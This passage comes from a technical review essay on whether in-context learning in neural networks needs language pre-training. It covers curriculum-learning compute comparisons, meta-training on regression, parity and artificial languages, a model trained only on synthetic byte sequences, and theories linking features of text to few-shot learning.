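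They also measured whether different series pulled the weights in the same direction. In the pre-trained network, the series did so from the first step. In the random network, the directions were almost unrelated until between steps 64 and 256, and the loss began to fall only then. This looks like a short plateau that pre-training let the network skip.

A year earlier, Riachi and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, had reported the opposite. They trained Google's T5 on time series from both pre-trained and random weights, using three model sizes from 60 million to 770 million parameters and three random seeds. The randomly initialised models levelled off early, while the pre-trained ones were still improving when training ended. The team concluded that no amount of extra data would let the randomly initialised models catch up, and contrasted this with Hernandez and colleagues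 (2021), who found that the gap closed as training data increased.

### Looking ahead in a proof

The largest speedup comes from a reasoning task. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (Huang, Nickell et al., 2026) gave networks a set of premises and a conclusion to prove, and trained them to name the next step of the proof without writing out any intermediate reasoning. For example, the premises might say that Alex is a zorbi and that every zorbi is both a blick and a fep. Further rules lead from each of these to other invented categories, but only one chain ends at the conclusion. The look-ahead is the number of steps the network has to follow before it can tell which chain is right.

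Training began with a maximum look-ahead of 1, which rose by one whenever the network got 98% of its latest 800 examples right. The premises change from problem to problem, so the network has to read them from the prompt. But the prompt states every rule and gives no worked examples, and the search procedure is always the same. The task therefore tests using context more than inferring a task from demonstrations.

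*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that pre-trained models progress faster from easy to hard problems. Huang and colleagues later measured how much faster. The table gives the training compute needed to complete each look-ahead, in thousands of PFLOPs (one PFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations).

| Look-ahead | Pythia-1.4B, pre-trained | Pythia-1.4B, random | Ratio | Qwen3-0.6B, pre-trained | Qwen3-0.6B, random | Ratio |
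|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.07 | 79.7 | 74 | 0.62 | 74.8 | 121 |
| 16 | 7.75 | 636 | 82 | 2.35 | 285 | 121 |
| 24 | 28.2 | 1,640 | 58 | 5.78 | 618 | 107 |
| 32 | 73.6 | 4,410 | 60 | 10.8 | 1,360 | 126 |
| 48 | 385 | – | – | 25.4 | 2,220 | 87 |

With a budget of 1.5 million PFLOPs, the randomly initialized networks reached 23 (Pythia) and 35 (Qwen). The pre-trained networks reached the same levels with about 53 times less compute for Pythia and 117 times less for Qwen. The Qwen ratio probably overstates the benefit of pre-training on text alone, because the "pre-trained" weights came from the released model, which had already been trained further after pre-training. Pythia had only been pre-trained.

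These ratios also leave out the compute used for pre-training. Huang and colleagues ran the same curriculum on Pythia-1.4B checkpoints saved at different points in pre-training, so we can estimate the total compute with their formula of six operations per parameter per token. The figures below are again in thousands of PFLOPs.

| Text seen before the curriculum | Cost of that text | Curriculum cost to look-ahead 24 | Total |
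|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,640 | 1,640 |
| 2.1 billion tokens | 18 | 259 | 277 |
| 21 billion tokens | 178 | 203 | 381 |
| 210 billion tokens | 1,780 | 28 | 1,810 |

Pre-training on a fairly small amount of text therefore cut total compute to about a sixth. The longest pre-training run used roughly as much total compute as training from scratch at this depth, but much less at look-ahead 32 (about 1.8 million PFLOPs against 4.4 million). Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have to spend the pre-training compute.

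Huang and colleagues also found signs of a higher ceiling. Progress slowed as the look-ahead grew, and they fitted a curve that levels off:

L = L_max (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)ᵏ))

Here L is the look-ahead after compute C, L_max is its limit, and C₀ and k set how quickly the curve approaches that limit. For Qwen3-0.6B, the fitted limit was about 324 when training started from pre-trained weights and 120 when it started from random ones.

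### Why do the studies disagree about the ceiling?

Task difficulty explains part of the difference in results. In the forecasting experiment of Roger and colleagues, even a random network whose main layers stayed frozen ended with about the same error as the other networks. If frozen random layers are good enough, the test can show little about whether pre-training raises the ceiling. The look-ahead task always leaves room for improvement because its problems keep getting harder. But difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the two time-series studies, which trained on similarly broad collections of data.

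How the random networks were trained may matter more in the T5 study, where pre-trained networks improved with size but randomly initialised ones did not, and the larger random ones tended to do worse. A network with 770 million parameters should be able to represent nearly anything that one with 60 million can. If it levels off at a higher loss, the likely cause is poor training, and a different weight scale or learning rate might have helped. Riachi and colleagues used the software's default initialisation.

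Randomly initialized networks seem to need different training settings from pre-trained ones. Huang and colleagues tuned each kind separately and gave the random Qwen network a learning rate six times as high as the pre-trained one, because random networks made little progress at the rates suited to fine-tuning. In the pseudorandom task, random networks trained without easier sequences learned only within a narrow range of learning rates. A researcher who uses the pre-trained network's settings for both can easily mistake poor tuning for a limit on what the random network can learn.

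The training procedure can also create an apparent ceiling for a pre-trained network. When Huang and colleagues skipped the curriculum and trained pre-trained Qwen3-0.6B directly on look-aheads of up to 256, its accuracy stalled at about 45%. With the curriculum, the network reached 98% from the same starting weights, so those weights cannot have set the limit at 45%.

That leaves the fitted limits, 324 for the pre-trained run and 120 for the random run. The pre-trained run reached a look-ahead of 244, but the random run stopped at 61, about half of its fitted limit. We can learn little from a fit that far from the limit. In the same study, Pythia-2.8B stopped at 57% of its fitted limit, and a curve with no limit predicted the training steps needed for its later stages equally well.

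The compute ratios are a further reason to doubt that pre-training raises the ceiling. If pre-training only made learning faster by a constant factor, the random run would follow the same curve as the pre-trained one, stretched out in time, and would have the same ceiling. The ratio would then stay constant, whereas it should eventually rise if the random run were approaching a lower ceiling. For Qwen, the ratio stays around 100 and shows no sign of rising.

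Stretching the fitted pre-trained curve (C₀ = 770,000 PFLOPs, k = 0.547) by a factor of 100 gives the following predictions for the random run.

| Compute, thousands of PFLOPs | Look-ahead predicted by the stretched curve | Look-ahead the random run reached |
|---|---|---|
| 285 | 15 | 16 |
| 1,360 | 34 | 32 |
| 2,220 | 43 | 48 |
| 4,820 | 64 | 61 |

A shared limit of 324 therefore fits the random run to within about five steps. The run slowed more than the stretched curve towards the end, gaining 13 steps while the curve gained 21, so its limit could still be lower. An easy check would be to refit the pre-trained curve using only its first 61 stages. If the fitted limit fell from 324 to near 120, the apparent difference in ceilings would probably come from stopping the random run early.

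There is strong evidence that pre-training reduces the training a model needs, but not yet that it raises the ceiling. With a fixed budget, though, a large enough saving has much the same effect as a higher ceiling. If the random Qwen network needed a hundred times as much compute as the pre-trained one, it would take about 149 million PFLOPs to reach the pre-trained network's look-ahead of 244, roughly 31 times what Huang and colleagues gave it.

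## How far can models get with no language pre-training?

The value of pre-training can also be judged from the other side, by looking at what networks achieve when they never see any text.

### One family of functions at a time

Garg and colleagues meta-trained their random network to reduce the average of

(1/(k + 1)) Σᵢ (M(Pᵢ) − f(xᵢ₊₁))²

Here f is a newly drawn function, Pᵢ is a prompt with i demonstrations followed by the input xᵢ₊₁, M(Pᵢ) is the network's prediction, and i runs from 0 to k.

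The linear functions have the form f(x) = w·x, where w is a vector of 20 random coefficients. Least squares picks the smallest-norm w that fits the demonstrations, so it recovers the function exactly after 20 of them. At that point the transformer's error was 0.02, while always answering zero gives an error of about 1.

The network also coped with prompts unlike those in training, though it did worse on some of them. It tracked least squares closely when the demonstrations contained noise. In another test, each input coordinate kept the same sign in every demonstration, so the new input usually fell in a different region. The network's errors after 20 and 40 demonstrations, 0.062 and 0.004, were about three and seven times those on ordinary prompts, although Garg and colleagues describe the model as unaffected. The errors were still far smaller than copying the nearest examples would produce.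 When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the network matched least squares for ten demonstrations and then stopped improving.

The same training method worked for harder families of functions. On linear functions with only three non-zero coefficients, a transformer did about as well as Lasso, a standard method designed for such cases. A transformer also learned small decision trees from as few as 100 demonstrations, and the usual tree-fitting algorithms were not competitive. For many families, Garg and colleagues started training on simple functions and gradually made them harder, which sped up training drastically.

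### How many tasks does a network need to see?

Garg and colleagues could generate an unlimited number of functions. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead used a fixed list of M linear functions with eight coefficients each. They trained an eight-layer transformer from random weights on noisy examples of functions from that list. They used 128 million training sequences whatever the value of M, so a longer list meant fewer sequences per function.

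This set-up has two ideal predictors, and the network can be compared with both. A learner that knows the list would estimate the coefficients as

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the total squared error of function i on the demonstrations and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is Bayesian prediction with equal prior probability on each listed function and none on anything else. The other predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull towards zero. It is the ideal method for someone who expects any linear function, with coefficients drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

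Suppose there is one coefficient with a true value of 2.5, and the list contains only 1 and 3. Ten demonstrations all show the input 1 with the output 2.5, and the noise variance is 0.25. Ridge regression estimates 2.44. The learner with the list estimates 3.00 because its prior gives 2.5 zero probability, and more demonstrations like these only increase the probability it assigns to 3.

With up to about 64 functions, the transformer behaved like the learner with the list, doing very well on the listed functions and poorly on new ones. As the list grew, its behaviour moved towards ridge regression, and with 32,768 functions it did as well as ridge regression on functions it had never seen.

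Raventós and colleagues put the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions. They based this on training for longer on the same list, which made the network more like ridge regression above the threshold but more like the learner with the list below it. More data without more variety can therefore make a network worse at new tasks.

The result above the threshold is odd because the network was moving away from the learner with the list, which has the lower training loss, even though each function still appeared in roughly 4,000 sequences. This is an exception to the rule that enough meta-training gives a network the prior of its training tasks. Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour "non-Bayesian", but ridge regression is Bayesian under a broader prior, the distribution from which they had drawn the list, and the network behaved as if it had learned that distribution.

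It is unclear why the transformer does so. Raventós and colleagues built a blurred version of the list predictor, with the amount of blurring chosen to suit new functions, and the transformer still beat it. This is evidence against the simplest guess, that the network blurs functions together because it cannot store thousands of them precisely. Capacity does seem to matter, since a smaller network crossed over earlier, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² functions. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also lowered the threshold but reduced accuracy somewhat.

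The threshold grew slowly with the size of the problem, to about 2¹⁵ functions for 16 coefficients and 2¹⁶ for 32. The number of functions needed to cover the space grows exponentially, so this slow growth is encouraging for training from scratch. The figures are hard to apply to language because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-2 is above or below such a threshold.

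### Parity

Training on varied problems is not always enough for a model to learn in context. Bhattamishra and colleagues meta-trained transformers from scratch on parity functions and several other families of logical rule. A parity function picks some of the input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The table gives the percentage of final inputs labelled correctly. The feedforward network is an ordinary neural network trained separately on each problem's demonstrations.

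| Family of rules | Demonstrations | Always giving one label | Feedforward network | Meta-trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" of three conjunctions, 28 bits | 99 | 55.6 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| Weighted vote, 20 bits | 69 | 51.4 | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| Parity of 2 bits out of 10 | 139 | 50.6 | 100.0 | 53.7 |
| Parity of 3 bits out of 20 | 139 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.1 |
| Parity of any subset of 20 bits | 139 | 49.2 | 50.6 | 50.6 |

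The prompts contained plenty of information to identify the right bits. There are only 45 ways to choose two bits out of ten, and each random demonstration eliminates about half of the wrong ones. By the earlier halving calculation, an ideal learner would be 90% sure of the right pair after nine demonstrations. If the answer could be any subset of 20 bits, the learner would need 24. The recurrent and other attention-free networks that Bhattamishra and colleagues tried also stayed near chance, so attention does not explain the failure.

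Transformers can learn to handle sparse parities when given suitable demonstrations. In a further experiment, each sequence began with a few demonstrations chosen to identify the function uniquely, and transformers trained on such sequences labelled the later inputs perfectly. They could identify the relevant bits from the demonstrations and apply the rule, so the other networks failed because they had not learned to find those bits from random examples.

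At least part of this failure comes from the training. Kim and colleagues' network made no progress in a million steps on the parity of two bits out of ten, but learned it quickly once they mixed in a second task. Training on intermediate steps also helps. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) reports that a standard transformer learned sparse parities from demonstrations when it was trained to write out its working, and that the number of training functions it needed was roughly proportional to the number of bits. For the simpler problem of computing the parity of all the bits, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a much better theoretical bound on the final error when the network learns the intermediate steps.

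The chance-level scores show that even a suitable family of tasks can be useless for meta-training if the network can't start learning it. I would not take them as a limit on training from scratch, because the remedies that worked changed the training data without adding text.

### Compositional skill without English

Linear functions and parities have nothing resembling syntax. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) meta-trained a transformer with only 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 small artificial languages. Theirs is the original version of the method that Willkomm and colleagues later criticised.

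Each language had its own random grammar, with four words that stood for coloured circles and three that acted on other words. In one language, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "repeat the previous item three times", so "dax fep" meant three red circles. The network read 14 examples and then had to follow instructions that combined the words in new ways.

Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of problem to 25 people, who produced the expected answer 80.7% of the time. The network's sampled answers were right 82.4% of the time. The two rates are close partly because the training data included typical human mistakes at about the human rate. Stronger evidence of the network's ability is that the best of ten training runs got every instruction right when the network gave its most probable answer instead of a sampled one.

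They also applied the method to SCAN and COGS, creating variety by swapping the meanings of words between training sequences. In one SCAN test, the network has to use "jump" in new commands after seeing it only on its own. Accuracy was 99.8% with meta-training and 0.7% with ordinary training of the same transformer. On the 18 types of COGS sentence that put familiar words into new roles, accuracy was 99.1% with meta-training and 93.9% without. The pre-trained T5 that Yao and Koller fine-tuned scored 97% on those types.

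The meta-trained network got nothing right on longer SCAN commands or on the three COGS types with new sentence structures. T5 did barely better on those three types, so neither language pre-training nor this form of meta-training taught the models to handle the new structures.

The likely reason in Lake and Baroni's case is that swapping words varies their meanings but not sentence structure or length. They conclude that meta-learning works when a new problem resembles the training problems as a whole, even if its answer differs from anything in the demonstrations. In their artificial languages, where the grammars varied too, the network got 77.8% of the longer outputs right, compared with 72.5% for people.

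### A model of "languages" that no one speaks

All of these experiments trained and tested a network on much the same kind of problem. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) instead trained a transformer with about 300 million parameters on 150 billion synthetic tokens, with no real data of any kind, and then gave it Wikipedia text as input. They call the model the Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM).

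PFLM reads and predicts bytes, the units in which computers store all text. A byte is eight bits and has 256 possible values. Each training sequence comes from a newly drawn recurrent causal model, a small set of equations in which each quantity depends on a few others at the previous moment. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich call each of these models a synthetic language, though it has no words or meanings.

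1. It creates between 8 and 32 nodes, each holding a number between −1 and 1, and gives each node from two to eight random "parents" among them.
2. It draws an equation for each node from six families, which include weighted sums, polynomials, small neural networks and decision trees. It also draws the coefficients, a further function that reshapes the result, and a noise level for the whole language.
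3. It sets the nodes to random starting values and then updates them repeatedly. Most nodes change at every step, but a few change only every 2, 4, 8 or up to 64 steps and hold their values in between.
4. After each step it looks at the first eight nodes and notes whether each is in the upper or lower half of its range. Those eight bits are the next byte.

The update for node i is

hᵢ(t + 1) = clip(σᵢ(fᵢ(parents of i at time t)) + noise)

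where fᵢ is the node's equation, σᵢ is the reshaping function, and "clip" cuts off anything outside the range from −1 to 1. In some languages the program makes two rounds of updates for each byte.

If the eight nodes give 01000001, the byte is 65, which ordinary text files use for the letter A. It has no such meaning in the synthetic language, and the next language will use it differently. PFLM receives only the bytes. The other nodes are hidden but influence what comes next, so predicting well requires tracking much of the earlier sequence.

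The training sequences started at about a thousand bytes and grew in six stages to about a million. From the number of tokens in each stage, I estimate that PFLM saw about 37 million languages, each only once. Memorising a language therefore could not help it, and it could lower its loss only by getting better at working out an unfamiliar language from its opening bytes. This makes all of its training a form of meta-training.

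This gives PFLM a Bayesian prior over sequence generators. The noise gives every possible sequence a nonzero probability, so the prior doesn't rule out English. But training probably included nothing like English, so only a test can show whether the skill carries over to it.

### What happened when PFLM read Wikipedia

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich froze PFLM's weights and fed it long stretches of Wikipedia in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. They measured its loss on each byte, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave that byte. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, PFLM's loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. A loss of 2.4 bits corresponds to choosing among about five equally likely bytes.

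The differences between languages are hard to interpret. An English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two, and a Chinese, Hindi, Japanese or Korean character three. In a three-byte script, 0.9 bits per byte would be 2.7 bits per character. The second and third bytes of a character are also often easy to guess.

Some of the drop is also easy to achieve, since byte frequencies alone are enough to bring the loss down to about 5 bits per byte. An ordinary compression program's result on the same text would help in judging the rest, because such programs also start with no information about the language and adapt as they process the text. The published comparison with compressors leaves out Wikipedia and covers six other kinds of data. It gives average bits per byte (lower is better) over stretches of about half a million bytes. Gzip mainly exploits repeated strings, while PPMd predicts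 each byte from the few before it.

| Data | gzip | PPMd | PFLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 2.40 | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| Molecules, written as text | 1.47 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Proteins | 4.44 | 4.13 | 3.89 |
| DNA | 2.25 | 2.09 | 1.94 |
| Piano music | 3.93 | 2.99 | 2.63 |
| Speech recordings | 6.35 | 4.90 | 4.18 |

PFLM compresses best in every row. It uses about 15% fewer bits than PPMd on source code and speech, and 6% fewer on proteins. The DNA result means little, because guessing at random among four letters takes only 2 bits per letter, which already beats both gzip and PPMd. The comparison also ignores program size, and PFLM has 300 million parameters while gzip is tiny. Still, those parameters contain nothing learned from code, music or speech, so they must contribute a general ability to find structure in a sequence.

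PFLM also predicted some sequences that follow exact mathematical rules. One marks each whole number as prime or not prime. After a million numbers, PFLM's loss was 0.28 bits per number, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that uses only the frequency of primes. The improvement reflects only a modest discovery about primes. By my calculation, ruling out large even numbers lowers the loss to 0.30, and also ruling out multiples of 3 lowers it to 0.25. PFLM never did better than guessing on the binary digits of π, whose rule can't be seen in the digits.

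Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich acknowledge that PFLM still predicts Wikipedia text less accurately than modern language models trained on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to its context length. PFLM could not continue learning beyond a million bytes, which is roughly 200,000 English words and far less than even a small training corpus.

PFLM's second weakness, which matters more for few-shot learning, is that it needs many demonstrations. In one test, the prompt consisted of pairs of three-digit numbers, each labelled to show which was larger. With 8,192 demonstrations, PFLM was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, and 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. Most people who use language models would expect one to do this with a handful of examples. PFLM had to learn from the prompt what the digits stood for and how they were ordered, which any model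 trained on text has already learned. It needs so many demonstrations because its broad prior covers almost any task but gives each one a low starting probability.

PFLM's weights were never trained on language, but Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the generator's settings, such as the number of nodes and the amount of noise, by how well the training carried over to natural language. Those few settings cannot contain a vocabulary or a grammar, but they could have steered the prior towards sequences that resemble text. The same method might do worse if the settings were chosen without testing on language.

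An earlier study suggests that the approach can work with other generators. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), a transformer trained on the output of random computations could predict several unfamiliar datasets from context alone, and larger models predicted them better. After further training on real data, the transformer learned faster and generalised better than without the synthetic stage. Training from random weights is slow partly because the network has to develop general mechanisms first, and pre-training on random computations can apparently provide some of them.

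### Instilling a prior and then training on English

McCoy and Griffiths also began with artificial languages, but used them to find starting weights for a network they then trained on English. PFLM's prior instead operates while the model processes a prompt.

McCoy and Griffiths drew 25,000 formal languages, each a set of strings defined by a rule, from a distribution that favoured short rules. They built the rules from a small set of operations. One repeats a pattern, giving AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, much as English can add one prepositional phrase after another. Another keeps two separate parts of a string matched. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on some strings and tested it on others. They used the test errors to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network, because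 the method worked less well with transformers.

Both the method and the choice of languages mattered. Ordinary pre-training on the same 25,000 languages worked substantially worse. Networks prepared without the repetition operation were slower to learn formal languages that needed it. The effects on English were harder to predict. The networks prepared without repetition were worse on average at sentences with several nested phrases, as expected. But removing the matching operation did not reduce the networks' tendency to give a higher probability to a sentence they had just processed, although McCoy and Griffiths had thought the operation would explain that tendency.

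It is also doubtful that the network acquired the intended prior. Well and colleagues tested one of the prepared networks on strings made of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, it could tell when a string should end for up to 38 As, but it failed at every greater length they tried. The Bayesian learner that McCoy and Griffiths used as their standard had found the actual rule, which works at any length. Their measure did not reveal this difference because it considers only the 25 most common strings. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that networks meta-trained on formal languages do not acquire a preference for simple languages. They argue that the networks learn useful mechanisms instead.

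### Rich training data or human language?

The claim that in-context learning needs pre-training on text can mean that it needs human language in particular, or only that it needs a large and varied supply of sequences. PFLM is strong evidence against the first interpretation because it was never trained on human language, yet it adapts to six languages and several kinds of non-linguistic data with its weights frozen.

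The second interpretation fits both the failures and the successes. Raventós and colleagues' network could not learn new functions when it was trained on too few, and Lake and Baroni's could not handle new sentence structures when only the words had varied. But the variety has to be of the right kind, and in most of these experiments the researchers knew what the test would be when they wrote the program that generated the training data. A text corpus contains translations, sums, lists and arguments that nobody had to design, which may be the main practical reason language pre-training produces such flexible learners.

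Training on human language also has an advantage that no random generator can match, because most tasks people put in prompts are about the world or written in words. A model that knows French and English can pick up a translation task from two example word pairs. PFLM would first have to learn both vocabularies, which the prompt doesn't contain. The Minnow networks learned to use new words after training on a few million words of English, which suggests that this kind of task can require only a small amount of language.

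It is still unclear whether text also gives a better general prior, one that helps with data unrelated to language. The frozen GPT-2 that labelled bit strings by their nearest neighbours suggests that text helps somewhat in this way, but the model it was compared with had random weights and no synthetic training. A fairer comparison would train PFLM's architecture twice, once on 150 billion bytes of real text and once on 150 billion synthetic bytes, and then test both models on protein sequences, speech recordings and text in a script that neither had seen. If the model trained on text reached a given loss after fewer bytes, human language would be contributing something besides variety.

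## What in pre-training could produce such a prior?

Web pages rarely look like few-shot prompts, yet training on them produces models that use such prompts well. Researchers have proposed several features of text that could explain this, and have tested most of them by adding the feature to artificial data or removing it from real data.

### Working out what kind of document it is

Xie and colleagues base their model of text on the fact that a document tends to keep to one subject. In the model, each document has a hidden concept θ, such as "short biography", with prior probability p(θ). The concept sets the probabilities in a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits a word from each. Biographies, for example, often go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict a document's later words well, a network has to infer the document's concept from the earlier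 ones.

A model must make the same inference to complete a prompt that pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian", then names Marie Curie. Let S be the n demonstrations, x the new input and θ* the concept behind them. The derivation has three steps.

1. The posterior predictive formula weights each concept's answer by p(θ | S, x), which is proportional to p(S, x | θ) p(θ).
2. Dividing every weight by p(S, x | θ*) leaves their proportions unchanged. Each is then proportional to exp(n·r(θ)) p(θ), where r(θ) = (1/n) log [p(S, x | θ) / p(S, x | θ*)].
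3. For the right concept r is zero, so its weight stays at p(θ*). If r(θ) settles below zero for every other concept, their weights shrink exponentially as n grows, and only θ* remains.

The difficulty is in step 3, because a prompt is not a natural document. In a biography, "German" leads to an occupation and not to another person's name. These unnatural joins could make a wrong concept look better than the right one. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept still wins if, for every other θ,

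Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side is the average evidence against a rival concept θ in one demonstration, summed over its tokens. The right side is an upper bound on how much the join between demonstrations, meaning the separator and the start of the next demonstration, can favour θ. Suppose a typical demonstration is eight times as probable under the right concept as under θ, and each join can favour θ by at most a factor of two. Each demonstration then cuts θ's relative weight to a quarter or less, and five cut it to about a thousandth or less. If each join could favour θ by a factor of ten, the theorem would guarantee nothing. Longer demonstrations help because they add evidence without adding joins.

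The proof also assumes that the network has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, that θ* is one of the concepts in that text, and that separators such as line breaks are not much more typical of one concept than another. The theorem describes the limit of many demonstrations, where the size of p(θ*) doesn't matter as long as it isn't zero.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens from five such concepts and trained small networks on them. With a 50-word vocabulary, a 12-layer transformer given 64 demonstrations got 81% of answers right. Demonstrations didn't help when the training text had only one concept or random transitions between words, or when the prompt came from a concept outside the original five. So the theory explains how a model recognises a kind of task it met in pre-training, but not how it learns a new one.

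Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey, describes an analysis that bounds the error by log(N)/τ for a mixture of N components and a context of length τ. This bound has the same form as Azizian and Hasan's, since each of N equally likely tasks has a prior probability of 1/N.

Researchers dispute whether real language models behave this way. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. For example, if such a learner gives the next coin toss a 60% chance of heads, its forecast for the toss after that must also be 60% when averaged over both possible results of the next toss. The violation is a problem for any claim that these models do exact Bayesian inference over tasks. It doesn't rule out a looser version of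 the claim, because order does matter in most text, and an ideal predictor of text could expect it to matter in coin tosses too.

### Recombining familiar operations

Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, tried to explain how a model can handle tasks outside a fixed list. They assumed that text is compositional, meaning that writers build it from reusable operations, such as naming a country's capital or saying the same kind of thing about each item in a list. If a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, the simplest explanation is that one operation is repeated for each country. A model that has learned how text combines operations should assign that explanation a higher probability than coincidence, even if it has never seen these pairs listed together.

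They define D as the number of steps in the shortest description of a task, and Rₙ as the number of extra steps needed to repeat it n times. For an ideal predictor, the expected number of errors over a run of n demonstrations is at most proportional to

Rₙ + D

If Rₙ grows more slowly than n, the error rate falls to zero. In the paper's model, a description of length D has a probability of at least exp(−ρD), for some constant ρ. A longer description can therefore require more demonstrations, just as a lower starting probability did in the halving calculation.

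Hahn and Goyal then trained transformers of up to 85 million parameters on four kinds of artificial text about 30 objects and 10 functions that link them. The networks trained on text generated by five hidden Markov models, as in Xie and colleagues' experiment, could not do the test tasks. Other networks trained on ready-made prompts, where each prompt listed inputs and outputs for one function. They learned to apply a single function but nothing harder. Networks trained on documents generated by small random programs with loops and variables beat chance on every group of tasks, including some that combined several functions.

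Training on ready-made prompts, a simple form of meta-training, produced a less flexible learner than training on program-generated documents, which were not laid out as demonstrations. Fewer than 0.02% of those documents happened to contain a valid test prompt, and a network trained without the ones that did performed about as well. Removing loops or the introduction of new variables from the programs made in-context learning impossible, but removing if-then conditions did no visible harm.

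These documents are still very different from English. Each repeats structure much more than ordinary writing does, and they share no vocabulary or grammar with one another.

### Rare words that come in bursts

A network can also lower its loss by memorising, and Han and Padó's experiments suggested that memorised answers interfere with learning from the prompt. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which properties of the data favour memorising and which favour learning from the prompt. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets.

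Each training sequence had eight labelled characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Unlike in meta-training, a character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could read its label from the context instead. To test in-context learning, Chan and colleagues used characters absent from training and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1.

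Models trained on more bursty sequences were better at in-context learning and worse at remembering labels. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects, and in-context learning needed both burstiness and many characters. It also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, which is a mild form of label shuffling. Text has similar properties. A rare surname may appear ten times in one article and then not again for millions of words, and many words change their meaning with the context.

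Word frequencies in text are also very uneven. By Zipf's law, the r-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/r^α, with α near 1 in many languages. With 1,600 items and α = 1, the ten most common would make up 37% of the data. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, a steeper skew weakened in-context learning, but an uneven distribution seems to let it coexist with memorisation. When all characters were equally common, the network learned only from context and memorised nothing. At α = 1, it memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from context.

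Recurrent networks of the same size failed to learn in context from these data, but in Xie and colleagues' experiment, recurrent networks did better than transformers (96% against 81% in the comparison above). In-context learning therefore needs a suitable architecture as well as the right data, and which architecture is suitable depends on the data.

### Taking patterns out of real text

The experiments so far used artificial data, so they show what can produce in-context learning, but not what does so in real text. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, for parallel structures. These are pairs of phrases in the same context window that follow a similar template. For example, an article might say "mortality rates again in 2015" and, some sentences later, "infant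 mortality in 2013".

Chen and colleagues found the pairs by training GPT-2 for one small step on earlier phrases and measuring how much this raised the log-probability of the last token in a later phrase. A large rise suggests that the phrases are instances of the same small task. They then replaced the last token of the highest-scoring later phrases with a random one, trained GPT-2 models further on the altered text, and tested them on nine tasks with 64 to 128 demonstrations.

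| What Chen and colleagues damaged | Average relative fall in in-context accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant context but are not in parallel structures | 17.5% |
| Parallel structures other than repeated phrases | 37.9% |
| All parallel structures | 51.1% |

For the smallest GPT-2, accuracy above guessing fell from 17.3 points with clean training text to 5.1 with the parallel structures damaged. For the largest, it fell from 38.7 to 24.0. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, the models trained on this damaged text did as well as those trained on text with random damage. They could still do the tasks, but they had become worse at learning them from a prompt.

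This is the most direct evidence about real text, though it comes from models that could already learn in context, because Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to start from random weights. Their changes to the text also put a random word wherever an earlier phrase would have helped the prediction, which trained the models to ignore such phrases instead of just withholding practice at using them. The experiment shows that this kind of training can undo in-context learning. It is plausible that parallel structures built the ability in the first place, but that is still an inference.

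Some few-shot tasks may need no such structure. Wibisono and Wang, in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, proved that a much simpler model can complete certain word analogies. It predicts a missing word by adding up the vectors of the other words in the sentence, ignoring their order. Given some countries with their capitals and then "Egypt", it can answer "Cairo" because the two words often occur together. Tasks that apply a pattern to unfamiliar tokens, such as giving the first letter of a word, do require the model to use word order.

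Their tests of Meta's Llama 2 are consistent with this. After six country-capital pairs, the model named the seventh country's capital correctly 96% of the time when it was also the country's largest city, but only 58% of the time when it wasn't. A model that answers such a prompt correctly may have learned little from it beyond which kind of word to produce, though Wibisono and Wang do not claim that transformers rely on co-occurrence.

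### The source of the text

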